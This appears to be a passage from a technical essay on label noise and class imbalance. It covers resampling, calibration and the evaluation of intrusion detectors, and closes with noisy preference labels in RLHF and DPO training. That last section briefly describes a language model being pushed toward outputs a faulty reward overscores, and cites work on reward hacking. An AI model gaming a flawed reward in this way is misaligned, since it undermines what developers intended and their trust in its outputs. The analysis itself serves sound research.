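The study does not fully settle whether resampling helps intrusion detection. Many intrusion detectors are neural networks, the type of model that gained most from SMOTE, though the small network tested performed poorly. Elor and Averbuch-Elor also excluded 48 datasets on which CatBoost already had an AUC above 0.99, because resampling could hardly improve those results. The same rule would probably exclude many intrusion benchmarks.

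A newer benchmark is consistent with most of these results. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 636 pairs of dataset and model, covering 106 datasets and six types of model. SMOTE gave a higher G-mean, a measure that combines recall and the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, in 83.5% of the pairs, but a higher AUC in only 49.7%. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did, and class weights did about as well as SMOTE. They also tested TabPFN-3.5, a large network pre-trained to classify tabular data, on 38 tasks, where SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017.

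The limited evidence from network traffic supports the same conclusion. *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (2026) tested focal loss with and without SMOTE oversampling of the training data. For a rare group of attacks that break in from outside, SMOTE raised recall from 80% to 95%, but precision fell from 89% to 69% and F1 from 0.85 to 0.80. For an even rarer group, in which an ordinary user gains full control of a machine, F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.39. A lower threshold would also have raised recall and reduced precision, but the excess false alarms suggest that focal loss and SMOTE together overcorrected for the imbalance. *ST-GAT* cites another comparison, in which overlap between classes limited the gains from resampling on UNSW-NB15, while detectors did well on TON IoT without resampling.

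### Damage to the probabilities

Even when resampling doesn't hurt the ranking, it can make the scores useless as probabilities. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, on data from 3,369 patients with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant, and resampled only the training data. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data found 31% of the malignant tumours. Undersampling, copying malignant cases and SMOTE each raised this to around 70%, and so did lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data.

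In their simulations with a 1% base rate, resampling typically made the estimated odds at least 90 times too high, close to the factor of 99 that the odds formula predicts for balanced classes. A patient with a real risk of 1% would get an estimate of nearly 50%. A simple recalibration removed this error on average, but resampling had not improved the ranking, so there was no reason to resample.

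The damage can be smaller with tree-based models. Liu tested random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets, again resampling only the training data, and measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Average results were:

| Training method | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
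| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Copying the rare class | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 |

On these five datasets, SMOTE improved the ranking slightly, and Liu considers the added calibration error small. But four of the datasets had only two or three common examples for every rare one. In the fifth, where the base rate was 1.4%, SMOTE raised the calibration error from 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, which is more than the base rate.

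Undersampling raised the error on that dataset to 39.5 points. Liu attributes this mostly to the training set having only about 50 records, because another balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few records from the effect of changing the class mix.

None of these calibration tests used a base rate as low as 0.1%. The odds formula implies that full balancing causes more distortion as attacks become rarer.

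### Resampling before the split

Published gains can also come from a mistake in testing. If an engineer copies the attacks before separating the training and test sets, copies of the same attack can end up in both. SMOTE causes a subtler version of this problem when it is applied before the split, because an artificial attack in the training set may lie between a training attack and a test attack. The detector can then score well by memorizing training examples.

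Resampling the test set to balance the classes is a separate mistake, because it inflates precision. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99% on a balanced test set. In the worked example, the same detector would flag 800 attacks and 9,990 benign flows, a precision of 7%.

Both mistakes seem to be common. Intharah and colleagues drew 300 papers at random from those that applied resampling to a practical problem, and examined the full text of 110 applications. In 46, the researchers resampled all the data before splitting it, and another 23 didn't make the order clear. In 46, they computed results on resampled test data. Only nine compared resampling with class weights or a tuned threshold. AI systems did the coding, and Intharah and colleagues checked part of it, so the exact counts may be slightly off. Only 22 of the 289 papers that turned out to be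 applications were about security.

### When the rare class contains wrong labels

The comparisons above mostly assume that the labels are correct. In the worked example, 999 of the 1,799 flows labelled as attacks are benign, so any method that gives flows with that label more influence on training also gives these errors more influence.

To balance the classes by copying, an engineer would need about 555 copies of each flow labelled as an attack, and roughly 554,000 of those copies would be of benign flows. Undersampling has a similar effect because it removes correct labels. If the engineer keeps all the attack labels and one in a thousand of the benign labels, the training set contains 999 benign flows labelled as attacks and about 998 labelled correctly, which raises the false-label rate *b* from 0.1% to 50%.

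With unlimited data and class-conditional noise, neither the noise nor the weights would change the order of the scores. But a real detector has to judge each flow from a limited number of similar ones. Suppose it averages over groups of 100 benign flows, and one flow in a group has a false attack label. Without weights, the group's score is 1%. If that label counts 555 times, the score is 555/(555 + 99), or 85%. About one group in ten contains a false attack label, so with a threshold of 0.5 the detector would flag around 95,000 harmless flows. Lowering the threshold to an equivalent level instead of using weights has the same problem, because a score of 1% would then trigger an alarm.

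SMOTE adds new labeling errors to the existing ones. More than half of its starting points would be benign flows mislabeled as attacks. If it also chose their partners at random, only 20% of the artificial attacks would lie between two real ones. Because it chooses nearby partners, real attacks will pair with each other more often. But mislabeled flows will also pair with each other and fill regions of ordinary traffic with artificial attacks. *ST-GAT* warns that points created this way inside another class act as label noise. Intharah and colleagues describe a test for this in which researchers hide part of the common class, run SMOTE on the rest, and check whether artificial examples land closest to the hidden ones. One research group found that they often did.

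Focal loss has a related weakness because it gives more weight to examples that are hard to fit, including those with wrong labels. If two benign flows both score 0.01 and one is mislabelled as an attack, the mislabelled flow contributes about 460 times as much to the ordinary loss as the other. With focal loss at γ = 1.5, it contributes about 450,000 times as much.

Class weights helped in the malware experiments by Wu and colleagues, even though many labels were wrong. But the test sets contained equal numbers of samples from each class, so weighting also brought the effective class proportions in training closer to those in testing. The gain may not carry over to traffic in which attacks are rare.

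An engineer should therefore correct the attack labels before balancing the classes. In the worked example, that leaves 800 correctly labeled attacks. The 200 hidden attacks then matter less for balancing, since each counts once as benign while each known attack counts more than 1,200 times. Weights still can't help with a kind of attack that has no labeled examples to multiply.

The next priority is to find more examples of the rarest attacks. After that, a sensible starting point is a strong model trained on the natural mix of attacks and normal traffic, with its scores adjusted to the network's base rate and a threshold that weighs the harm from missed attacks against the harm from false alarms. Resampling is worth adding only if it improves on that model's results on test data that hasn't been resampled.

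## Testing a detector when attacks are rare and labels are imperfect

A detector's test scores are hard to interpret when attacks are rare, even if every label is correct. Wrong labels make this worse, and formulas can't correct all of the resulting error.

### The base-rate argument

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a site with a few dozen computers that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is a real attack, which is the detector's precision. With *p* for the base rate,

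precision = *p* × recall / [*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate].

Precision is the share of records that are attacks and raise an alarm, divided by the share of all records, attack or benign, that raise an alarm.

If the detector catches every attack and flags one benign record in 100,000, precision is 0.00002/(0.00002 + 0.00001), or about two-thirds. If recall falls to 70%, precision is still 58%. But if the detector flags one benign record in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then means about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true alarms.

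Axelsson thought that operators would start to ignore a detector if half of its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. The exact share of false alarms that security staff would tolerate is therefore a guess, but few people would keep reading alarms if 98% of them were false.

He then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, including all the anomaly detectors he plotted. Some others came close, including the best of the signature detectors, which look for patterns of known attacks. That was better than he had expected in an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999). But the signature detectors were tested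 on simulated traffic, and he suspected the harmless traffic was too similar in training and testing to cause many false alarms.

Suppose the detector in the worked example has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and about 500 of the 999,000 benign flows, so its precision is 64%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision on other networks would be:

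| Share of flows that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% (worked example) | 64% |
| 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.002% (Axelsson's site) | 3.5% |

Published F1 scores depend on the base rate in the same way. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks of known types, with a false-positive rate of about 1% and F1 scores of about 0.99. But attacks made up more than a quarter of the test set. If attacks were 0.1% of traffic, the same detectors would have a precision of about 9% and an F1 of about 0.17.

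### What each measure rewards

Accuracy, the share of all flows the detector classifies correctly, has the same weakness as the overall label error rate, because benign flows dominate both when attacks are rare.

Two other common measures summarize performance across every possible threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls, and the area under it is the AUC used in earlier sections. A random ranking has an ROC area of 0.5 whatever the base rate. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and a random ranking has an area under this curve equal to the base rate, or 0.001 in the worked example. Precision-recall areas from datasets with different base rates therefore aren't directly comparable.

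A more practical measure is recall at a fixed alarm budget. The analysts decide how many alarms they can read, and the tester measures what share of the attacks is among that number of top-scoring flows.

These measures can disagree sharply. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two detectors with the same ROC area, 0.8. The first spreads attacks evenly over the range of scores and gives most benign events low scores. The second gives most attacks high scores but spreads benign events evenly, so many of them also score high. If the flows in the worked example had these score distributions, and analysts could read 500 alarms, the results would be:

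| | First detector | Second detector | No alarms at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.88% | 99.85% | 99.90% |
| ROC area | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Attacks found | 138 | 2 | 0 |

The silent detector ranks first on accuracy, and the other two can't be distinguished by ROC area. They can be distinguished by precision-recall area, but an analyst learns little about the day's work from a value of 0.12 and would find "138 attacks in 500 alarms" much easier to understand.

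### The dispute over precision-recall area

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that precision-recall plots are better for imbalanced data because people misread ROC plots. In their simulation, one detector found 500 of 1,000 positives and produced 160 false positives when there were 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, it produced 1,600 false positives. Its precision fell from about 75% to 25%, but its ROC curve didn't change.

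They also retested programs that search DNA for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that help control other genes. On one test set, with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, the top program depended on the measure. RNAmicro had the highest ROC area, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest precision-recall area, 0.106, but a ROC area of 0.772.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that the precision-recall area is better for comparing models when classes are imbalanced. They show that the two areas are closely related:

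ROC area = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of [FPR(*t*) / alarm rate(*t*)].

Both averages are over the scores *t* of the real attacks. FPR(*t*) is the false-positive rate when the threshold is *t*, and the alarm rate is the share of all events that score above *t*. The alarm rate is tiny at high thresholds, so dividing by it gives false positives there much more weight.

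McDermott and colleagues consider the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, in which the model swaps an attack with the benign event directly above it. The swap raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever it happens, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. Suppose the fifth attack in the worked example moves from 11th place to 10th. The precision-recall area then rises about 500,000 times as much as it would if the 900th attack moved from rank 100,001 to 100,000.

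This preference can be harmful when the data contain groups with different base rates. McDermott and colleagues simulated one group with 5% positives and another with 1%, then repeatedly chose small changes to the ranking that improved either ROC area or precision-recall area. Choosing by ROC area improved both groups about equally. Choosing by precision-recall area favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. By analogy, a company that chose a detector by precision-recall area might detect attacks better on its frequently attacked web servers and worse on its rarely attacked laptops.

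McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when nobody knows how the model will be used, when missed positives are especially harmful, or when the model must benefit several groups fairly. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are much worse than missed positives and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when chemists can test only a few candidate drugs.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly ask which plot gives readers a realistic idea of performance, while McDermott and colleagues ask which single metric to use for choosing between models. But the general claim has spread widely. With help from language models, McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that didn't make the claim. *VAE-Inf*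 (2026) still makes it, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier.

Both recommendations partly apply to intrusion detection. A missed attack can do great damage, which favours the ROC area, but analysts can read only the highest-scoring alarms, which favours the precision-recall area. The limit on alarms seems more important. To catch 99% of attacks, the first detector in the table above would have to flag 96% of benign flows and the second only 68%. This difference increases the second detector's ROC area, but it would still produce more than 680,000 alarms, which is too many for any team to read.

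Recall at the team's actual budget avoids most of this dispute. It depends on the budget, however, so testers should report it for several, such as 100, 500 and 2,000 alarms a day. *VAE-Inf* uses a related approach on card payments, flagging the top 0.17% of scores because 0.17% of the payments are fraudulent. This gives every method the same budget, but a bank would have to know its fraud rate to copy it. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for spotting early cancer, similarly notes that neither area by itself shows how many false alarms users will face.

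### How often security papers make these mistakes

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers published at four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes. More than half of the papers at least partly used unsuitable performance measures, and 10% clearly ignored the base rate when interpreting their results. In 90% of the papers the data were at least partly unrepresentative, and 73% used at least some information in training that would not be available in practice, such as statistics computed on the test set.

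These counts are now mainly of historical interest, and the 30 papers were chosen as examples rather than drawn at random. The researchers who wrote them seemed to think the problem was wider, as 77% of the 49 who answered a survey agreed that security papers often ignore the base rate. Newer counts, such as Intharah and colleagues' count of resampling mistakes, cover narrower errors.

Arp and colleagues also show that the choice of measure can hide a flawed test. They trained a malware detector, Drebin, on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play as well, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but recall fell from 96% to 85%. In the first test, the detector had partly learned to recognise an app's store. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was Google Play's web address.

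They recommend reporting precision and recall for rare attacks, and computing the ROC area only up to a false-positive rate that analysts could handle. If a test set contains too many attacks, they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. This only partly solves the problem because the coefficient also depends on the base rate. It is 0.76 for the detector in the worked example, but would be 0.90 with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows.

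### What wrong labels do to the scores

So far the tester has known the true class of every flow. In the worked example, 20% of attacks are now labeled benign (*a* = 0.2), and 0.1% of benign flows are labeled as attacks (*b* = 0.001). We assume for now that, within each true class, the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the labeling mistakes.

The detector raises about 1,400 alarms, 900 for real attacks and 500 for benign flows. Attack labels cover 720 of these 900 attacks and, on average, 0.5 of the 500 benign flows, so the tester counts 720.5 correct alarms. The apparent precision is 720.5 out of 1,400 alarms, or 51%, and the apparent recall is 720.5 out of 1,799 attack labels, or 40%.

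| Measure | Against true classes | Against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 64% | 51% |
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 0.050% | 0.068% |
| ROC area | 0.99 | 0.72 |

Recall suffers most because 999 of the 1,799 flows labelled as attacks are benign, and a detector that correctly ignores them is scored as missing attacks. Even a perfect detector would have an apparent recall of only 44% and an apparent precision of 80%. Anyone who saw a recall of 40% without knowing about the label errors would probably reject a fairly good detector.

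The change in the ROC area has a simple explanation. The area is the chance that a random flow labelled attack scores higher than a random flow labelled benign. Let *f* be the share of attack labels that are false (0.555 here) and *h* the share of benign labels that hide an attack (0.0002). If both labels are right, the chance is the true area. If both flows belong to the same true class, it is one half. If both labels are wrong, it is one minus the true area. Adding up the cases gives

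measured area = (1 − *f* − *h*) × true area + (*f* + *h*)/2.

A detector with a true area of 0.99 has a measured area of 0.4445 × 0.99 + 0.278 = 0.72. A perfect detector's measured area also rounds to 0.72. Wrong labels compress the range from 0.5 to 1 into the range from 0.5 to 0.72, so real differences between good detectors become hard to see.

However, Menon and colleagues showed that the order of detectors doesn't change. The same holds for balanced error, the average of the missed-attack share and the false-positive rate. But label noise can change the order of detectors ranked by F1 score. A cautious detector that found 620 attacks with no false alarms would have a true F1 of 77%, slightly better than the 75% of the detector in the example. Against the noisy labels, the cautious detector would score 41% and the other 45%, so a team that used F1 to choose between them would pick the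 worse one.

### Correcting the scores

If *a* and *b* are known, the tester can recover the true values. The earlier formula for a detector's learned scores applies to any group of flows: if π is the share that are real attacks, the share with an attack label is *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)π. Setting this equal to the observed share and solving for π gives

true share = (observed share − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

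This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The tester applies the correction twice. Among the alarms, the observed share is 0.515, so the true share is (0.515 − 0.001)/0.799 = 0.643. The true precision is therefore 64%, and about 900 alarms are real attacks. Among all flows, the observed share is 0.001799, so the true share is 0.000799/0.799 = 0.001, or 1,000 attacks. Recall is 900/1,000 = 90%.

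The second calculation is fragile because it subtracts two small and similar numbers. If the tester assumes that *b* is 0.0005, the formula gives 1,625 attacks and a recall of 55%. The results for other values are:

| Assumed *b* | Estimated attacks | Corrected recall | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1,625 | 55% | 64% |
| 0.0009 | 1,125 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.001 (true value) | 1,000 | 90% | 64% |
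| 0.0011 | 875 | 103% | 64% |
| 0.002 | below zero | meaningless | 64% |

The earlier audit of 300 attack labels put *b* between about 0.0009 and 0.0011. Even this narrow range leaves the corrected recall anywhere from 80% to an impossible 103%.

Errors in *a* have the opposite effect. Both calculations divide by 1 − *a* − *b*, so *a* cancels out of recall, but precision depends on it directly. The audit's range for *a*, from 5% to 42%, gives a corrected precision between 54% and 89%. A tester who wants a reliable estimate of precision is better off reading a few hundred alarms.

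### When the detector and the labels make the same mistakes

The correction also assumes that a detector is no more likely to miss attacks mislabeled as benign than correctly labeled ones. This is often false, because many detectors learn from the same rules or antivirus engines that are later used to label the test data.

In the extreme case, the detector copies the rules exactly. It flags all 1,799 flows with an attack label and nothing else, so its measured precision and recall are both 100%, but its true precision is 44% and its true recall is 80%. The correction raises the measured precision to 125%, which is impossible, so the tester can at least tell that something is wrong.

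A partial overlap is more dangerous because the results look reasonable. Suppose a detector finds 600 attacks, all of which the rules also found. It also raises 500 false alarms, 100 of them for benign flows that the rules also mislabelled. The tester counts 700 correct alarms out of 1,100. The correction gives a precision of 80% and a recall of 87%, but the true values are 55% and 60%. Accurate values of *a* and *b* don't help, because the calculation already used them.

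Tests with imperfect labels can also favour a detector that repeats the labelling source's mistakes over one that improves on it. Suppose the rules used for labelling catch 800 of 1,000 attacks. One detector catches the same 800 and misses the other 200. A second catches 90% of both groups, or 900 attacks in total. If both wrongly flag the same small number of harmless events, the first appears better because it matches 800 attack labels and the second matches only 720. The test also counts as false alarms the 180 attacks that the second detector catches but the rules missed.

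The tester can't tell from the original labels how much the mistakes overlap. Finding out requires a blind audit like the one described earlier, based on evidence that the rules don't use, such as records from the affected machines.

### How to run the test

The test data should come from a later period than the training data. Attacks and ordinary traffic change over time, and flows from one attack can be nearly identical, so a random split puts close copies in both the training and test sets. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* compares random and chronological splits on three of its detectors. With a random split, their false-positive rates were close to the 1% target. When the earliest 70% of each type of traffic went into training and the latest 30% into testing, the rates rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%. One neural network's recall on known attacks also fell, from 99.9%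 to 96.2%. The traffic covered only five days, so the drift over several months on a real network could well be larger.

The engineer should fix the threshold before looking at the test data. Choosing it afterwards makes the detector look better than it would in use, where the threshold has to be set before the traffic arrives.

Relabelling should start where attacks are most likely to be. In the worked example, again with unrelated mistakes, the alarms and the old labels divide the million flows into four groups:

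| Group | Flows | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, attack label | about 720 | 720 |
| Alarm, benign label | 679 | 180 |
| No alarm, attack label | about 1,079 | 80 |
| No alarm, benign label | about 997,500 | 20 |

Relabelling the first three groups means checking 2,478 flows, which takes about 41 hours at one minute each and finds 980 of the 1,000 attacks. If the reviewers make no mistakes, this gives the exact precision. It also gives a first estimate of recall, 900/980 or 92%, which is slightly too high because 20 attacks have not been found.

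The tester then takes a weighted sample of the last group, checking more of the high-scoring flows, as in the earlier audit. If 2,000 checks among the low-scoring flows find no attacks, almost 1,500 could still be hidden there, and recall could be as low as 36%. An honest report would give 92% as the recall on attacks that either the labels or the detector found, and a much wider range, reaching down to 36%, as the recall on all attacks.

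Some flows will still have uncertain labels after relabelling. Arp and colleagues warn against removing these flows from the test set. The tester can instead give a range for each score, as with the undecided labels in an audit.

Results should also be reported separately for each type of attack. Engelen and colleagues criticised the original CIC-IDS2017 experiments for reporting only pooled scores, which hid poor results on some attacks much as the overall accuracy did. Each result needs a confidence interval, because the rare types have few test cases. If a detector catches 29 of the 32 web-attack flows in the cleaned test set, its recall is 91%, but the 95% interval runs from 76% to 97%. Even this is probably too narrow, since several flows may come from one attack and so aren't independent. Counting whole attacks instead of flows would give a wider, more realistic interval.

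A separate test should leave each attack family out of training in turn. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the four detectors that caught nearly all known attacks caught on average 76%, 40%, 26% and 23% of the attacks in families they had not seen. This drop was not visible in the pooled results on known attacks.

Finally, the tester should recalculate precision for the network where the detector will run and state the assumed base rate. On a network with a million flows a day, 0.1% of them attacks, the detector in the worked example would raise about 1,400 alarms a day, which would take three analysts most of a working day to read. If the false-positive rate rose by 60%, the largest of the increases above, the detector would raise about 300 more false alarms a day and its precision would fall from 64% to 53%.

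## Training language models on noisy preferences and rewards

Developers also train language models on labels from people and programs that are sometimes wrong. These labels usually record which of two responses a judge preferred, or whether an answer matches a recorded solution. Much of the theory of detector training still applies. The main difference is that a language model generates its own outputs, so training can push it towards outputs to which a faulty reward gives too high a score.

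### From comparisons to rewards

To collect preference labels, a developer takes two responses to the same prompt and asks a person or an AI system which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these labels to train a reward model, which scores any response. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, explain, the link between scores and labels usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two responses, then

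P(judge prefers A) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the loss

−ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)),

which raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It compares the language model with a frozen copy from before training. A response's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability, where β is a constant that the developer sets. The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with these implied rewards. With β = 0.1, making the chosen response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely gives a reward difference of only 0.14, or a 53% chance of the recorded preference.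 To reach 73%, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes in word probabilities can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of them.

Suppose a judge reverses each preference with probability *e*. In the earlier notation *a* = *b* = *e*, so a true preference probability *p* becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. If *e* is below 0.5, this stays on the same side of 50% as *p*, so the better response in each pair still tends to win, but the learned scores move closer together. With *e* = 0.2, no response can win more than 80% of the time, so the difference between two learned scores can't exceed 1.39.

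The compressed leads are also inconsistent with each other. If A truly leads B by 3 and B leads C by 3, then with *e* = 0.2 the labels imply a lead of 1.22 for each of those pairs, but a lead of only 1.38 for A over C, instead of the sum, 2.44. No set of scores fits all three leads, so the fitted scores depend partly on which pairs the developer compared. This problem didn't arise for detectors, which score each event separately.

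### Errors, biases and disagreements

Careless errors, such as a tired judge clicking the wrong button, are fairly harmless in large datasets because they go in both directions and mostly cancel out.

Collecting more labels doesn't cancel out a bias that judges share. If judges tend to prefer long answers, more labels only reinforce the reward model's bias toward length. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which reward models gave too much weight to length, phrasing and style. Agreement between judges doesn't rule out such a bias, since judges who share it agree with one another. Length bias produces instance-dependent noise, which most affects pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

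Judges may also disagree because they want different things. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *CleanRM* where one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. They call both reasonable, but still assume that one is the "true preference" and that a judge who picks the other has introduced noise. This assumption seems hard to justify, because if 60% of users want practical help and 40% want sympathy, the split reflects a real difference between users and neither label is wrong.

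Treating disagreement as noise can still be reasonable. When a model gives everyone the same answer, the majority's preference is a sensible default. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and on questions of fact or safety a developer may not want to treat a popular wrong answer as a matter of taste. The Bradley–Terry model can also represent a 60–40 split as a small difference in reward, about 0.4, without anyone having to decide why judges disagreed.

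The argument for modelling disagreement is that a single score hides who disagreed. A developer who knows that beginners prefer one kind of explanation and experts another can serve both groups, whereas the average serves only the larger one. Noise correction can hide the disagreement completely. If an engineer assumes a flip rate of 40%, a real 60–40 split in preferences becomes (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.8) = 1, which means unanimous agreement.

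An engineer can't tell from the labels alone whether preferences are really split 60–40 or unanimous with 40% of the labels flipped, because both produce the same data. It would help to collect several judgements per pair, with some information about each judge, and to ask the same judge twice, since carelessness makes people contradict themselves more than stable tastes do. I would treat disagreement as noise only where the engineer can say what a correct label would be.

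Finer labels preserve some of the information. Afsharrad and colleagues use ratings from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). Their method learns how large a lead in reward corresponds to each rating. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs for testing reward models, it ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a Bradley–Terry model that ignored the strength of each preference. The average lead of the wrong response also fell from 3.8 to 0.5, but part of that drop could reflect smaller scores overall, because the method penalises large thresholds between ratings.

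### How noisy are preference labels?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated noise rates for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
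| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab, which implements the confident learning procedure described earlier, flagged these labels, and nobody checked them by hand. The paper doesn't name the classifier whose predictions Cleanlab used.

The figure for HH-RLHF is probably far too high. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 comparisons, half of the 321,600 labels in the table. This suggests that Pan and colleagues labelled each response separately, as good if a judge chose it and bad if not. But whether a response wins depends on its rival, so a judge can choose a poor answer over a worse one or reject a good answer for a better one.

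Suppose responses range evenly from worst to best and the better one in each pair always wins, so every label is correct. A perfect classifier that sees one response at a time would still disagree with 25% of the labels. Confident learning uses stricter thresholds, but even with ideal probabilities it would estimate that 17% of the labels were wrong. A similar problem could affect SHP, whose preferences come from votes on Reddit comments.

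As with attack labels, HelpSteer's low overall error rate of 3.58% is weak evidence that the rare class is labeled accurately. HelpSteer's labels are ratings of single responses, which Pan and colleagues split into high and low. If they measured prediction error against these two classes, their published results imply that only about 10% of test responses belonged to the smaller class. The number of wrong labels across the dataset could then equal roughly a third of the number of responses in that class.

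Comparing old labels with the choices of a newer, stronger model has the same weakness. Suppose people make the wrong choice in 10% of pairs and the new model does so in 20%, independently. They will disagree on 26% of pairs, but the people will be wrong in only 31% of those disagreements. If both favor longer responses, they will agree on some wrong choices, and the comparison will miss those errors. Estimating human error from any of the figures above would require a human review like the one in the audit of the National Vulnerability Database, with an option for "both reasonable".

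### Correcting for flipped preferences

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adapts DPO to a known flip rate *e*. Let L(chosen, rejected) be the ordinary DPO loss and L(rejected, chosen) the loss with the label reversed. The robust loss is

[(1 − *e*) × L(chosen, rejected) − *e* × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2*e*).

This is the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues with equal error rates.

The correction breaks down as *e* approaches 0.5, because the numerator becomes the difference between two equally weighted losses while the denominator approaches zero. The table shows the loss for a pair where the model gives the truly better response a 90% chance of winning. The last column follows from the paper's upper bound on the error of a simplified model. This bound has the same form as the earlier one for detectors, with 1 − 2*e* in place of 1 − *a* − *b*.

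| Flip rate | Loss if the label is right | Loss if it is flipped | Data needed to keep the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1× |
| 0.20 | −0.6 | 3.0 | 2.8× |
| 0.39 | −3.8 | 6.2 | 21× |
| 0.48 | −26.3 | 28.7 | 625× |

Averaged over random flips, the loss is 0.105 in every row, but at 0.48 it is an average of two very large numbers of opposite sign, so a small imbalance in the sample can cause an error much larger than the average itself. At 0.5, either response is equally likely to be labeled "chosen", so the labels contain no information. The rates of 0.39 and 0.48 match the estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP. An engineer who treated those estimates as true flip rates would make training very unstable in order to correct errors that may not exist. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that rates from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. Only UltraFeedback's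 estimate falls in that range.

Even a moderate *e* creates the same risk of overfitting as the corrected loss for detectors, because the loss has a negative term and therefore no lower bound.

Conservative DPO, an earlier method by Mitchell, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide by 1 − 2*e*. The loss therefore has a lower limit, which the model reaches on a single labelled pair by predicting the recorded choice with probability 1 − *e*. But *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) points out that the loss is biased. If everyone truly prefers A and 20% of labels are flipped, ordinary DPO learns a preference of 80%, conservative DPO learns 68% and robust DPO learns 100%. Conservative DPO doesn't correct for the flipped labels, though it may be useful because it makes the model more cautious about all its labels.

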